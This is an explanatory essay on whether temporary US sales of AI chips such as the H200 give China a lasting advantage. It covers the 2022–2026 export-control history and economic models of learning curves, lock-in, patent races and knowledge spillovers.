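# Does Selling Chips to a Rival Give It a Lasting Advantage? Short-Run and Compounding Effects in Technology Races

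## The question, and what the United States has allowed China to buy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make those chips. The restrictions have always had gaps. At various times American officials have let Chinese firms buy weakened chips, older chips or limited numbers of them, then withdrawn the permission or changed its price. Temporary access helps the buyer immediately. People who study or sell chips disagree about how much of that gain remains after several years, and about whether the seller gains more from the buyer's dependence than it loses by selling.

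In the months before November 2026, several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200 chips, Financial Express reported. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, began selling the H200 in 2024. The chip is two generations behind Nvidia's newest family, Rubin. What does a Chinese company gain from such a purchase after one year, and after five?

After one year, the firm's gain is mostly the computing power of the 10,000 chips minus that of whatever it would have used instead, perhaps chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, or Nvidia chips rented abroad. It may have used the extra computing power to build a better AI model or serve more customers.

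After five years the chips are worth little. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that American data centres were already retiring their H200s when Washington cleared the chip for China. So if the firm is still better off in 2031, the chips must have produced other gains, such as a model that won paying users, revenue that bought more chips, or engineers who learned to run large clusters. These gains can shrink over time, or they can compound, with each one making the next easier and widening the lead. There may also be an offsetting loss, because a firm that buys from Nvidia probably buys less from Huawei, which then has fewer customers to learn from.

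Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling chips to China makes Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans push them to develop their own alternatives. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argues that China will build its own chip industry regardless of US policy and that chips sold in the meantime only give it a boost. Others expect the effect of a limited sale to fade as the chips age, unless AI becomes decisive for economic or military power within the few years that the chips are useful. Both Huang and Amodei have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), which describes both men's views, notes Nvidia's financial interest in the Chinese market.

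### What the chips do, and what it takes to make them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To produce a reply, a computer multiplies those numbers by others that represent the user's text, and repeats the process for each word or part of a word it adds. An AI chip can do thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. An H200 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second.

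To train a model, developers set its numbers at random, run text through it, measure how badly it predicted each next word, adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. Training a large model on one chip would take centuries, so developers wire thousands of chips together and run them for weeks or months. The connections between chips then matter nearly as much as the chips themselves.

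Inference is the work of running the finished model. A single answer costs very little, but the questions keep coming, and the need for chips rises with the number of users and the length of the answers. A model that works for hours on a programming task uses far more computing power than one that answers a query about the weather. Research takes inference too, since developers have to test what they build. The H200 suits both jobs, so a firm with 10,000 of them has to decide how many go to the next model and how many to today's customers. (This is one reason why a count of chips says little about how good a firm's models will be.)

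Nvidia designs AI chips and pays a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make them. The factory needs scanners that print extremely fine patterns on silicon wafers, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these. Tokyo Electron of Japan supplies other essential machines. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor so that it spends less time idle waiting for data. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, produce most of the world's supply of this memory. Huawei can therefore design a capable AI chip and still be unable to get enough good ones. American limits on chipmaking equipment are a large part of why China struggles to reproduce advanced chips, according to NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026).

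"Selling technology to a rival" can mean selling a product, selling a tool or passing on know-how, and there is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect after five years.

A chip supplies computing power until it fails or newer chips make running it a waste of electricity. Owning 10,000 H200s does not bring a buyer any closer to being able to make the next one. A lithography scanner produces chips year after year, and the engineers around it improve with practice. Unit costs fall, or quality rises, as production accumulates, an effect economists call learning by doing. But a scanner needs spare parts and maintenance, usually from the company that built it, so the seller keeps some hold over the buyer. A bill before Congress in 2026 would at one stage have used that hold by barring ASML's employees from servicing some of the machines already in China. Know-how is the hardest to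 take back, because engineers who have learned to run a production process keep that knowledge after a licence lapses, and they can teach colleagues or change employers.

The categories overlap, which makes prediction harder. A firm that runs 10,000 H200s for a year learns a good deal about operating a large cluster. Some of that knowledge carries over to Huawei's chips, but some does not, because much of the work goes into software written for Nvidia's hardware.

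In 2026, American policy treated chips differently from the equipment used to make them. The Trump administration was approving sales of H200 chips to China by the spring, and in June Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. These policies are consistent if the advantage China gains from buying chips fades and the advantage from buying equipment lasts, but it is disputed whether the advantage from chips fades.

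### From the 2022 controls to the H200

An export control forbids the sale of listed goods to listed buyers or requires the seller to get a licence first. In October 2022, the Biden administration announced controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. It set a performance limit for chips, and Nvidia designed chips that fell just below it. A year later, the administration changed the limit to cover those chips and extended the rules to foreign companies with headquarters in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

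Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to fit under the new limits. Until the end of 2025, the H20 was roughly the most powerful chip that a Chinese firm could legally buy. Tang and Tran estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful, so the 10,000 H200s in the example match about 60,000 H20s. This ratio somewhat overstates the H200's advantage because it compares calculating speed. The H20 moves data in and out of memory almost as fast as the H200, which matters a lot for inference. For training, the gap is closer to sixfold.

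Permission to export a chip can also be short-lived, as it was for the H20. The Trump administration stopped its export in April 2025, then assured Nvidia three months later that sales could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it emerged that Nvidia had agreed, in return, to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from AI chips sold in China.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and its American competitor AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the legal text on 15 January 2026 as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Its officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips,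 but now they would consider each application on its merits.

The new policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000, according to JD Supra. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200's TPP is 990 times 16, or a little under 16,000. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is far above the limit.

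A licence comes with conditions:

- The exporter must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must disclose who will use the chips remotely.
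- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The last condition has a fiscal purpose as well. The chips come from Taiwan, and the detour through an American laboratory makes them imports, on which the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.)

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, justified the change in the bureau's announcement by saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," which is also Huang's argument. Tang and Tran doubt that the conditions can do much once the chips have arrived, since a buyer can pass them on, shell companies can hide the real user, and the line between civilian and military work in China is blurred. They also see no sign that the sales have altered China's drive to replace foreign chips. According to Khaleej Times'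 *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), Nvidia's top lawyer testified that the company had sought comments on the draft conditions from Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the likely customers, and had passed their position on to the government. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of their edits.

### How much arrived, and how it stopped

Chinese companies have received far fewer chips than the United States approved for sale. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to them. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had so far reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. In the quarter ending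 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2 percent of its revenue. Chinese firms could use fewer chips than these sales imply, because Beijing was limiting imports and some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Estimates of the effect of the 2026 sales will therefore be far too large if they are based on the number of licences.

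Chinese firms could also rent American chips. A company in Beijing can train a model over the internet on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, and for years this broke no American rule. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025 that would have narrowed this route, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the chip historian Chris Miller cites estimates that rented chips abroad supply a fifth of the AI computing power of Chinese technology companies, and that the share could have reached a third in 2027.

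On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that route. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H200s) to a company headquartered in China, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting its work among neighbouring sites. The limit also applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on their holdings. It has a large exemption for commercial recommender systems,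 which choose what shoppers and social media users see next, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

The threshold is low compared with the purchases Washington had been licensing. The firm with 10,000 H200s at home owned more than thirteen times as much computing power as it could now rent from a data centre abroad without a licence.

A day later Nvidia ended the sales as well. Colette Kress, who was standing in as chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its revenue forecast. She gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* and Financial Express. The government had not withdrawn its permission. China had access to the H200 for a little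 over eleven months on paper, or about three months counting from the August deliveries.

Congress may soon write some of the limits into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict the tools that ASML, Tokyo Electron and others sell there; its sponsors have replaced a ban on servicing existing machines with a requirement for American permission. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips. On the same day Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that America should always have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, a principle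 that leaves room for selling older ones. None of the bills had passed by 4 December. The AI Overwatch Act's ban would start one generation above the H200, so another sale of 10,000 H200s would apparently still depend on a licence, on Beijing and on Nvidia's willingness to ship.

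## What economic models say about when a temporary gain lasts

Suppose that another 10,000 H200s do reach a Chinese company, and that they make it better off by 10 units on some scale of capability. A one-line model helps to work out what is left of the 10 in later years:

lead next year = persistence factor × lead this year + new access

The lead is how far ahead the buyer is of where it would have been without any purchase. The persistence factor is the ratio of next year's lead to this year's if the buyer makes no new purchases. The lead fades if the factor is below 1 and compounds if it is above 1. The table shows the lead after a single purchase worth 10, and then with the same purchase made every year.

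| Years since first purchase | One purchase, factor 0.5 | One purchase, factor 0.9 | One purchase, factor 1.1 | Yearly purchases, factor 0.5 | Yearly purchases, factor 0.9 | Yearly purchases, factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 41.0 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 68.6 | 185.3 |

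If a single sale creates a lead of 10 that is multiplied by the same factor each year, the lead after one year is 9 with a factor of 0.9 and 11 with a factor of 1.1. An observer with a rough measure of capability could hardly tell the two apart. After ten years, the second lead is about seven times the first.

Yearly sales add up even when the effect of each one fades. If each year's sales add 10 to the buyer's lead and the factor is 0.5, the lead can never pass 20, because at 20 the buyer loses 10 a year and gains 10 a year. In general, the ceiling is the yearly access divided by (1 − factor), so at 0.9 it is 100. An official who defends each sale by saying its effect will fade may therefore be approving sales that together build a lead close to 100. If the sales stop after the fifth purchase, a lead of 41 at a factor of 0.9 is still 27 four years later, while at 0.5 almost nothing remains.

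A gain can compound while the buyer falls further behind. Suppose a Chinese firm starts 100 units behind an American one, buying chips cuts that gap to 90, and any gap grows by a tenth each year. After four years, the firm is 146 units behind without the chips and 132 behind with them. The benefit of the chips has grown from 10 units to 14.6, though the firm is further behind than at the start. So chip sales can give China lasting help even if China is not catching up.

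The hardware by itself has a low factor. If a firm would double its computing power every year anyway, the chips it bought this year make up half as large a share of its total next year, so the factor is 0.5 even before any chips break. Any higher factor has to come from what the firm does with the chips. The model's weak point is its single fixed factor. Most of the theory below is about why the factor changes, sometimes because the lead passes a certain size and sometimes because a new technology arrives.

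### Learning by doing

Economists describe the effect of practice on a factory's costs with a learning curve:

unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^β

Here β is negative, and the learning rate, 1 − 2^β, is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to a β of about −0.32. If the first million chips cost $100 each, the unit cost is $80 once the factory has made two million, $64 at four million, $51 at eight million and about $11 after ten doublings. Most of the saving comes from yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a memory chip's production, a factory may throw away 90 percent of its output, and with experience it can get that below 10 percent.

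The learning-curve formula alone does not imply that a head start in production compounds. Suppose two chipmakers are on the same curve with a 20 percent learning rate, and temporary access to better machines lets one make 20 million chips while the other makes 10 million. The leader's unit cost is then 20 percent lower. If both go on to make 10 million chips a year, that cost advantage shrinks to 12 percent after one year and 3 percent after nine. The leader keeps everything it learned, but its extra 10 million chips become a smaller share of its total output.

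To keep its full 20 percent cost advantage, the leader must keep making two chips for every one its rival makes, and to pull further ahead it must make more than two. Learning therefore compounds only through sales. A lower cost allows a lower price, which wins a larger share of the market and so brings more practice. A chipmaker that cannot expand, for example because it cannot buy enough high-bandwidth memory, still learns from the chips it makes but cannot use its lower costs to sell more.

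Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated the learning curve for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, using quarterly shipments from 32 firms over seven chip generations between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from market prices, each firm's share of sales and an assumed response of demand to price. Learning rates averaged 20 percent. The 28 percent figure common in policy debates at the time was based on a correlation between average prices and total output in the industry's early years.

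Their more useful finding for a dispute between rival countries is that a firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm's making one. The leader's advantage can still be small if other firms together make most of the chips. Suppose the world has made 50 million chips, 10 million of them by the leader, and each chip made by someone else counts for 0.3 of one's own. The leader's effective experience is then 10 + 0.3 × 40, or 22 million chips. A newcomer with no production of its own starts with 0.3 × 50, or 15 million. If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of experience, the newcomer's costs are only about 13 percent higher than the leader's. Without spillovers, it would start with no experience.

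Irwin and Klenow found that knowledge spread between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country. They could not tell how it spread, because engineers changing jobs, joint ventures and informal trades of information would all produce the same numbers. They also found no sign that Japanese firms learned faster than others, although many Americans in the 1980s believed they did.

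Experience with one generation of chip mostly did not carry over to the next. Practice with the 4K chip lowered the cost of the 16K chip, and practice with the 256K chip lowered the cost of the 1M chip. In the other five cases the effect was too small or too uncertain to matter. Between the 16K and 64K generations, seven firms entered without any experience and five left. Since a generation lasted three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting the industry might be short-lived. In the terms used here, the factor can stay near 1 during a generation if the leader keeps its share of output, then drop close to 0 when the next generation arrives.

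Other studies of chipmaking disagree on this point. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, examined EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power, and found that learning across generations was widespread. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* adds a reason why results might differ between firms. It attributes the fall in costs to engineers' deliberate work to raise yields. On this account, producing more does not guarantee learning, and part of the knowledge is specific to the production line where the engineers gained it.

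The industry's later history sits awkwardly with the idea that each generation starts the contest afresh. Thirty-two firms sold DRAM at some point between 1974 and 1992. High-bandwidth memory is stacked DRAM, and three companies now make most of it. Something carries over, whether it is know-how or only the money to build the next factory. (Either would raise the persistence factor, but a government can replace the money more easily than the know-how.)

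All of this describes the people who make chips. A Chinese internet company that buys H200s moves along no such curve.

### Lock-in

*Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of how past choices constrain later ones, starts with a simple kind of persistence. Firms keep old equipment running because they have already paid for it, and the effect ends when the equipment wears out. An H200 chip, as hardware, has roughly this kind of persistence. Railway track width persists for a different reason. Most of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the engineer George Stephenson had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. None of the original equipment survives, and engineers have usually preferred wider tracks, but the width persisted because each new line had to connect to existing ones.

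Economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the forerunner of his better-known 1989 article, shows how such an outcome can arise from chance. In its model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two new technologies, A and B. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each makes one permanent choice, picking whichever technology is better for them at that moment. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them.

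Puffert gives an example with numbers adapted from the 1989 article. At first, a buyer who prefers A gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and a buyer who prefers B gets the reverse. Each technology's value rises by 1 for every 10 people who have adopted it. While the two are nearly level, buyers follow their own taste, so A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each buyer. If A gets more than 20 adopters ahead, its added value outweighs the taste for B, and even buyers who prefer B choose A. A's lead then grows with every buyer. With these numbers, the market tips after roughly 400 adopters on average, and nobody can know beforehand which technology will win.

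In this model, the persistence factor depends on the size of the lead. While the lead is within a band of plus or minus 20, a small push neither fades nor grows on average, but outside the band it reinforces itself. If technologies instead get worse with use, as hydroelectric power does when good dam sites run out, buyers turn to whichever technology is behind, and the lead can never leave the band.

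The longer a government waits to reverse a lock-in, the larger the subsidy it needs. At a lead of 21, a subsidy of a little more than 0.1 per buyer wins back those who prefer B. After another thousand adopters, the subsidy has to exceed 100. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to revive the excluded technology may drive out the dominant one instead, so a government that wants both to survive has a very narrow range of subsidies to choose from. If selling chips to a rival can create dependence in this way, the seller's gain comes from sales made before the market tips, and sales made well after that add little. Nvidia's CUDA software is the usual candidate for this kind of lock-in.

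Arthur's result that one technology takes the whole market depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the technologies keep improving with use at a constant rate, without limit. Arthur notes that if the improvement levels off, the two can share the market. The second is that buyers consider only today's payoff, and that nobody owns either technology or has a reason to promote it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed that last pair of assumptions, as Puffert recounts. They used a second example from Arthur, in which A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every 10 adopters, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every 10. Without discounts, all buyers choose A, although B would be better for everyone once about 40 people had adopted it. But an owner of B could sell below cost. It would have to give the first 20 buyers discounts worth about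 63 units in total. After that, buyers would choose B without a discount, and the owner could raise the price to recover the loss.

Arthur's defenders reply, with Puffert's support, that people rarely know these payoffs in advance and that a market can tip before anyone does. This is a fair defence of the theory in general, but Arthur's account of markets drifting into lock-in by accident describes the contest over AI chips poorly. Nvidia owns the leading technology and has every reason to promote it, and the Chinese government knows which technology it wants to win and can pay for discounts for years. The useful part of Arthur's argument is the threshold, because it implies that the dependent buyer would have to spend more to break free as the lead grows.

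### Races in which the follower gives up

In the models so far, the rival keeps competing however large the gap, but in a patent race it may decide not to. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues study two firms that spend money trying to make the same discovery, where only the first to succeed gets the prize. Each firm's chance of success in any month rises with the time it has already spent on research. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if both kept going until the end, both would expect a loss.

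Now suppose one firm starts a week ahead. If neither quits, each firm eventually gains enough experience that continuing is worth the money even against a competitor. The leader reaches that point first. From then on it will not quit, and the follower, which has not yet reached that point, would lose money by staying. Both firms can work this out on the first day, so the follower quits then, even though its chance of winning may have been almost as good as the leader's. A tiny lead is therefore worth as much as a huge one, because either makes the follower quit immediately.

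The result depends on the follower being unable to get ahead. A firm cannot speed up its research in this version, so a follower that starts a week behind stays a week behind. Fudenberg and colleagues relax this in two ways. In the first, research has two stages, and a lucky follower may make the preliminary discovery before the leader does. The follower is then ahead, and the former leader may be the one to give up. In the second, firms can vary their effort but see each other's progress only after a delay, so the follower can overtake before the leader notices and responds. In both cases, firms that are close together may compete hard, and the laggard gives up only when it is far enough behind. As the delay shrinks towards zero, a tiny head start is again enough to make the follower give up.

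Christopher Harris and John Vickers found a similar pattern in their work on races with many steps in the same decade. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are level. A single burst of help could therefore have a lasting effect if it kept the follower from quitting, even if the follower was no better equipped a few years later.

The argument that a head start makes a rival quit assumes that research is unprofitable for both sides if neither gives up. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a head start deters nobody if each side would carry on regardless. This seems closer to the contest between the United States and China, since a government that regards AI as a matter of security will pay for research that loses money. There is also no single prize, because the second company to build a good AI model still finds customers, and the second country to do so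 still has the model. Economic models of races fit individual firms much better, since a start-up without state backing may well stop training its own AI models when it can no longer get chips.

### How success can delay the next technology

Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon described in 1993 how a country can lose its lead because it is ahead. In their theory of leapfrogging, a new technology arrives that is better in the long run but at first worse than the old one for people with years of experience with the old technology.

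Suppose workers in the leading country each produce 100 a year with the old technology, and competition for workers has pushed their wages up to 100. Workers in the lagging country produce 60 and earn 60. With the new technology, a worker in either country produces 80 a year at first and 200 after a decade of practice. No firm in the leading country adopts it, because the firm would have to pay 100 for a worker who produces 80. A firm in the lagging country adopts it because it pays only 60 for the same output. Ten years later, workers in the lagging country produce 200 each, while those in the leading country still use the old technology and produce not much more than 100.

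No fixed persistence factor can reproduce this lead, which lasts for years and then reverses. The reversal requires that practice with the old technology be of little use in the new one, that wages follow national productivity, and that no firm in the leading country be willing to take losses for ten years for the sake of later profit, perhaps because competitors would copy what it had learned. Irwin and Klenow's memory chips meet the first condition, but Gruber's do not. The third is doubtful for AI chips, because Nvidia and its largest customers can afford to lose money for a long time on a promising design.

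Temporary access can help or hurt the seller. A lagging country that buys the leader's current technology cheaply may become good at using it and put off switching to a new one, which protects the seller. If the seller then cuts off the supply, the old technology becomes expensive for the laggard and the new one looks better by comparison. In the theory, the new technology only has to be the better choice for a country with few alternatives, even if it is not superior at the time of the switch.

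### Governments that try to steer a rival's research

Firms are the only players in the models so far. *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) adds a government that understands how its trade policy affects research abroad. Foreign firms spend on research because they expect to profit from their discoveries, and the government can lower those expected profits through the future prices of its own exports.

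The simplest version has one sector and a home country that is still building up its technology. That country announces its export taxes years ahead and sets them so that goods cost more abroad now than later. Foreign firms expect smaller profits from their discoveries and face a higher interest rate, so they cut research and move workers into production. This makes research cheaper for the home country.

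Whether a Chinese chip designer invests now can depend on how long it expects Nvidia to stay in the Chinese market. For example, a designer could spend 100 now on a chip that would sell for four years, earning 40 in each year when Nvidia is shut out and 10 in each year when it is not. If the designer expects Nvidia to stay for the first year only, it expects to earn 130 and goes ahead. If it expects Nvidia to stay for all four years, it expects to earn 40 and drops the project, even though Nvidia's first-year sales are the same in both cases.

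Bai and colleagues write about taxes, not licences for AI chips, but the same reasoning suggests that how long a rival expects to have access matters as much as how much access it gets. Sales of the H20 and the H200 stopped and started so often that a Chinese chip designer could not sensibly have planned for four years of competition from either. If the reasoning holds, a policy that keeps starting and stopping gives the rival computing power but does little to discourage its research.

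A government would struggle to make a credible promise of lasting access. In Bai and colleagues' model, a government that announces future taxes always prefers, when next year comes, to set a higher tax than it promised. Foreign firms know this, so trade policy can influence only today's prices. The government must instead subsidise domestic research, which changes wages and interest rates abroad and leads foreign firms to do less research. This result holds even when markets work perfectly and there would otherwise be no reason for a subsidy.

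The result assumes that foreign firms look ahead and care about profit, and that the foreign government does nothing. According to Bai and colleagues, if the foreign government retaliates, both countries lose, but the foreign country loses less than it would have by staying passive, and the main mechanism still holds. Beijing has intervened, limiting imports of the H200 while Washington was allowing them. Chinese chipmakers could learn more about their future market from those limits than from any American announcement.

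### Export controls when knowledge travels with goods

The baseline model of Bai and colleagues leaves out the fact that buyers learn from what they buy, which matters a good deal in this dispute. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) makes this learning central. In its model, a country's new knowledge each year depends on its own research and on the research of every country it buys from, weighted by how much it buys. An export control therefore cuts the flow of knowledge to the buyer, and it also shrinks the seller's market, which gives the seller less reason to do research.

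To measure the first effect, Ma and colleagues used patent citations as a sign of where knowledge came from and compared them with trade between countries, industry by industry. Because knowledge might also cause trade, they focused on changes in trade that had outside causes, such as improvements in aircraft that made some routes cheaper than others. In their baseline estimate, citations rise by about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in trade, so doubling trade means roughly 24 percent more citations.

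One simulation represented American export controls on China as a 30 percent tax on American exports in six broad industries with military uses. The controls that Washington imposed after 2022 were licences and bans, not taxes. In the model's long run, China's technology in computers and electronics, the industry that includes chips, ends up 2.2 percent lower and America's 0.1 percent lower. American research in that industry falls by 1.1 percent. China's real income falls by 0.39 percent and America's by 0.06 percent. With a tax of 100 percent, China's income loss roughly doubles and America's hardly changes.

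In the simulation, Chinese firms do more research in some of the six industries, such as chemicals and machinery, once American products are gone, but not enough to make up for the lost knowledge. This extra research is the reason usually given for expecting controls to backfire. In computers and electronics, Chinese research falls by 1.2 percent. In a 2026 revision, Ma and colleagues again find that the controls reduce technical progress in both countries. Measured responses of Chinese firms are separate evidence and may or may not match these results.

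The sign of the result for China depends on the assumption that trade carries knowledge. When Ma and colleagues remove that assumption in a simplified version with two equal countries, the same export tax raises the target's technology and lowers the seller's. In the full simulation, the 30 percent tax costs China 0.39 percent of its income, but only 0.03 percent if technology cannot change at all. The larger figure is less credible if a shipment of AI chips doesn't carry knowledge the way an average shipment of goods does. The citations cover all kinds of goods, including machinery that engineers can study and take apart, while a buyer learns little about making chips from an H200.

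The model also assumes a high persistence factor. Knowledge never wears out, and the amount that flows in each year does not depend on how much a country already has. A one-off inflow therefore stays for good and shrinks only relative to a total that grows with the population. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and research and trade stay the same, a gain of 10 shrinks in relative terms to 9.6 after four years. Gains from chips themselves fade much faster, and the lessons engineers draw from them may fall somewhere in between.

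Ma and colleagues calculate which taxes on trade with China would be best for the United States. If Washington cares only about American income, the best policy is to subsidise exports of computers and electronics by 65 percent, because the larger market funds more American research. Real income rises by about 4 percent in the United States and 6.5 percent in China. American research in that industry grows almost fivefold in this calculation, which suggests that the model is far outside the range the data could test. If Washington also wants to make China poorer, the best policy is an export tax high enough to stop the trade. Real income then rises by 1.4 percent in the United States and falls by about 1 percent in China. If Washington can subsidise production at home directly, most of the reason for subsidising exports to China disappears.

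## The case that chips sold now strengthen the buyer for years

None of the economic models describes a buyer that uses purchased computing power to build AI. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, the Council on Foreign Relations and other American think tanks argue that this buyer is a special case because it can use computing power to get more of it.

### From chips to users and back to chips

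Phillips-Robins (2025) writes in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that a national lead in computing power has "compounding returns". Chips improve a company's products, better products earn more money, and the company puts some of that money into further research.

Nobody can tell without testing which changes to a model's design will help, so developers at the Chinese firm with 10,000 H200s try many on small models and keep the few that work. With more chips, they can try more each month. Phillips-Robins notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training the models it released or running them for customers.

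The firm can also train a larger model. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, according to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. A developer whose stock of chips stays the same soon falls behind in model size.

A better model attracts users, but the firm needs chips to serve them. According to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 100,000 H200s could in theory let the Chinese developer DeepSeek serve more than 800 million people a month, about as many as OpenAI reports. At that rate, 10,000 chips would serve about 80 million. Some users pay, and the firm spends part of the revenue on more chips.

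McGuire thinks a shortage of chips has kept Chinese companies from getting this started. In late 2025, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he attributes the gap mainly to how few chips the Chinese companies could buy.

A firm that doubles its computing power every year keeps only half of a one-off percentage lead after a year, so the lead grows only if the loop replaces more than half of it. Suppose a purchase of H200s leaves the firm with 10 percent more computing power than it would have had. To still be 10 percent ahead a year later, it must also buy 10 percent more new chips that year than it would have bought. If it buys only 5 percent more, the lead shrinks to 7.5 percent, and if it buys 15 percent more, the lead grows to 12.5 percent. Phillips-Robins writes that more revenue "should" mean more money to reinvest,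 but gives no figure. Whether the chips bring a compounding gain or only a large one that fades slowly depends on that figure.

### When AI does the research

The loop gets stronger if AI systems can do AI research themselves. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, an Institute for Progress report on the H200 and other chips of its generation, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) write that a strong lead in inference computing power "could be the key" to a larger lead in AI itself, to the extent that developers use AI to speed up AI research.

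Today a laboratory that wants more research has to hire people, who are scarce and take years to train. Suppose it has 100 researchers and a model, and that each copy of the model does a tenth of one researcher's useful work. A thousand copies would double the laboratory's research capacity, and the number it can run depends on how many chips it has. If the added research then leads to a way to run the model with half as many calculations, the same chips can run 2,000 copies.

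That last gain is the part of the argument most relevant to temporary access, because it needs no new purchase. Research of this kind could keep improving a firm's position after the seller stopped selling. The gain is limited, though, because the copies need to test their ideas, and the tests take up chips that could otherwise run more copies.

### Why a chip from 2024 would matter

Huang and others defend H200 sales partly by arguing that America keeps the newest chips for itself. Khan and colleagues reply that buyers can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, so the cost of a given amount of computing power matters more than the speed of each chip. They estimate that Chinese labs could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more, and expect Beijing to pay part of the difference.

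For inference the gap may be smaller. Nvidia advertised its Blackwell systems as 30 times better at inference than the H200. Khan and colleagues found that a factor of 2 came from letting only the newer chip use a faster number format, 3.5 from assuming poor connections between the older chips, and 2.5 from ignoring the Blackwell's higher price. Removing all three leaves a factor of about 1.7. If the buyer cannot improve the connections, the H200 does worse on the large models that companies typically sell. Industry experts told the researchers that this penalty would be a factor of 2.5 to 5.

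Rental prices cast doubt on Tang and Tran's remark that American data centres were retiring their H200s. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. Few companies were buying new H200s, but those already in data centres were heavily used.

Developers have used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years. If that pattern held, the H200 would stay useful for such training until roughly 2028, though Nvidia's faster release schedule could end that period sooner.

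### Counting the chips

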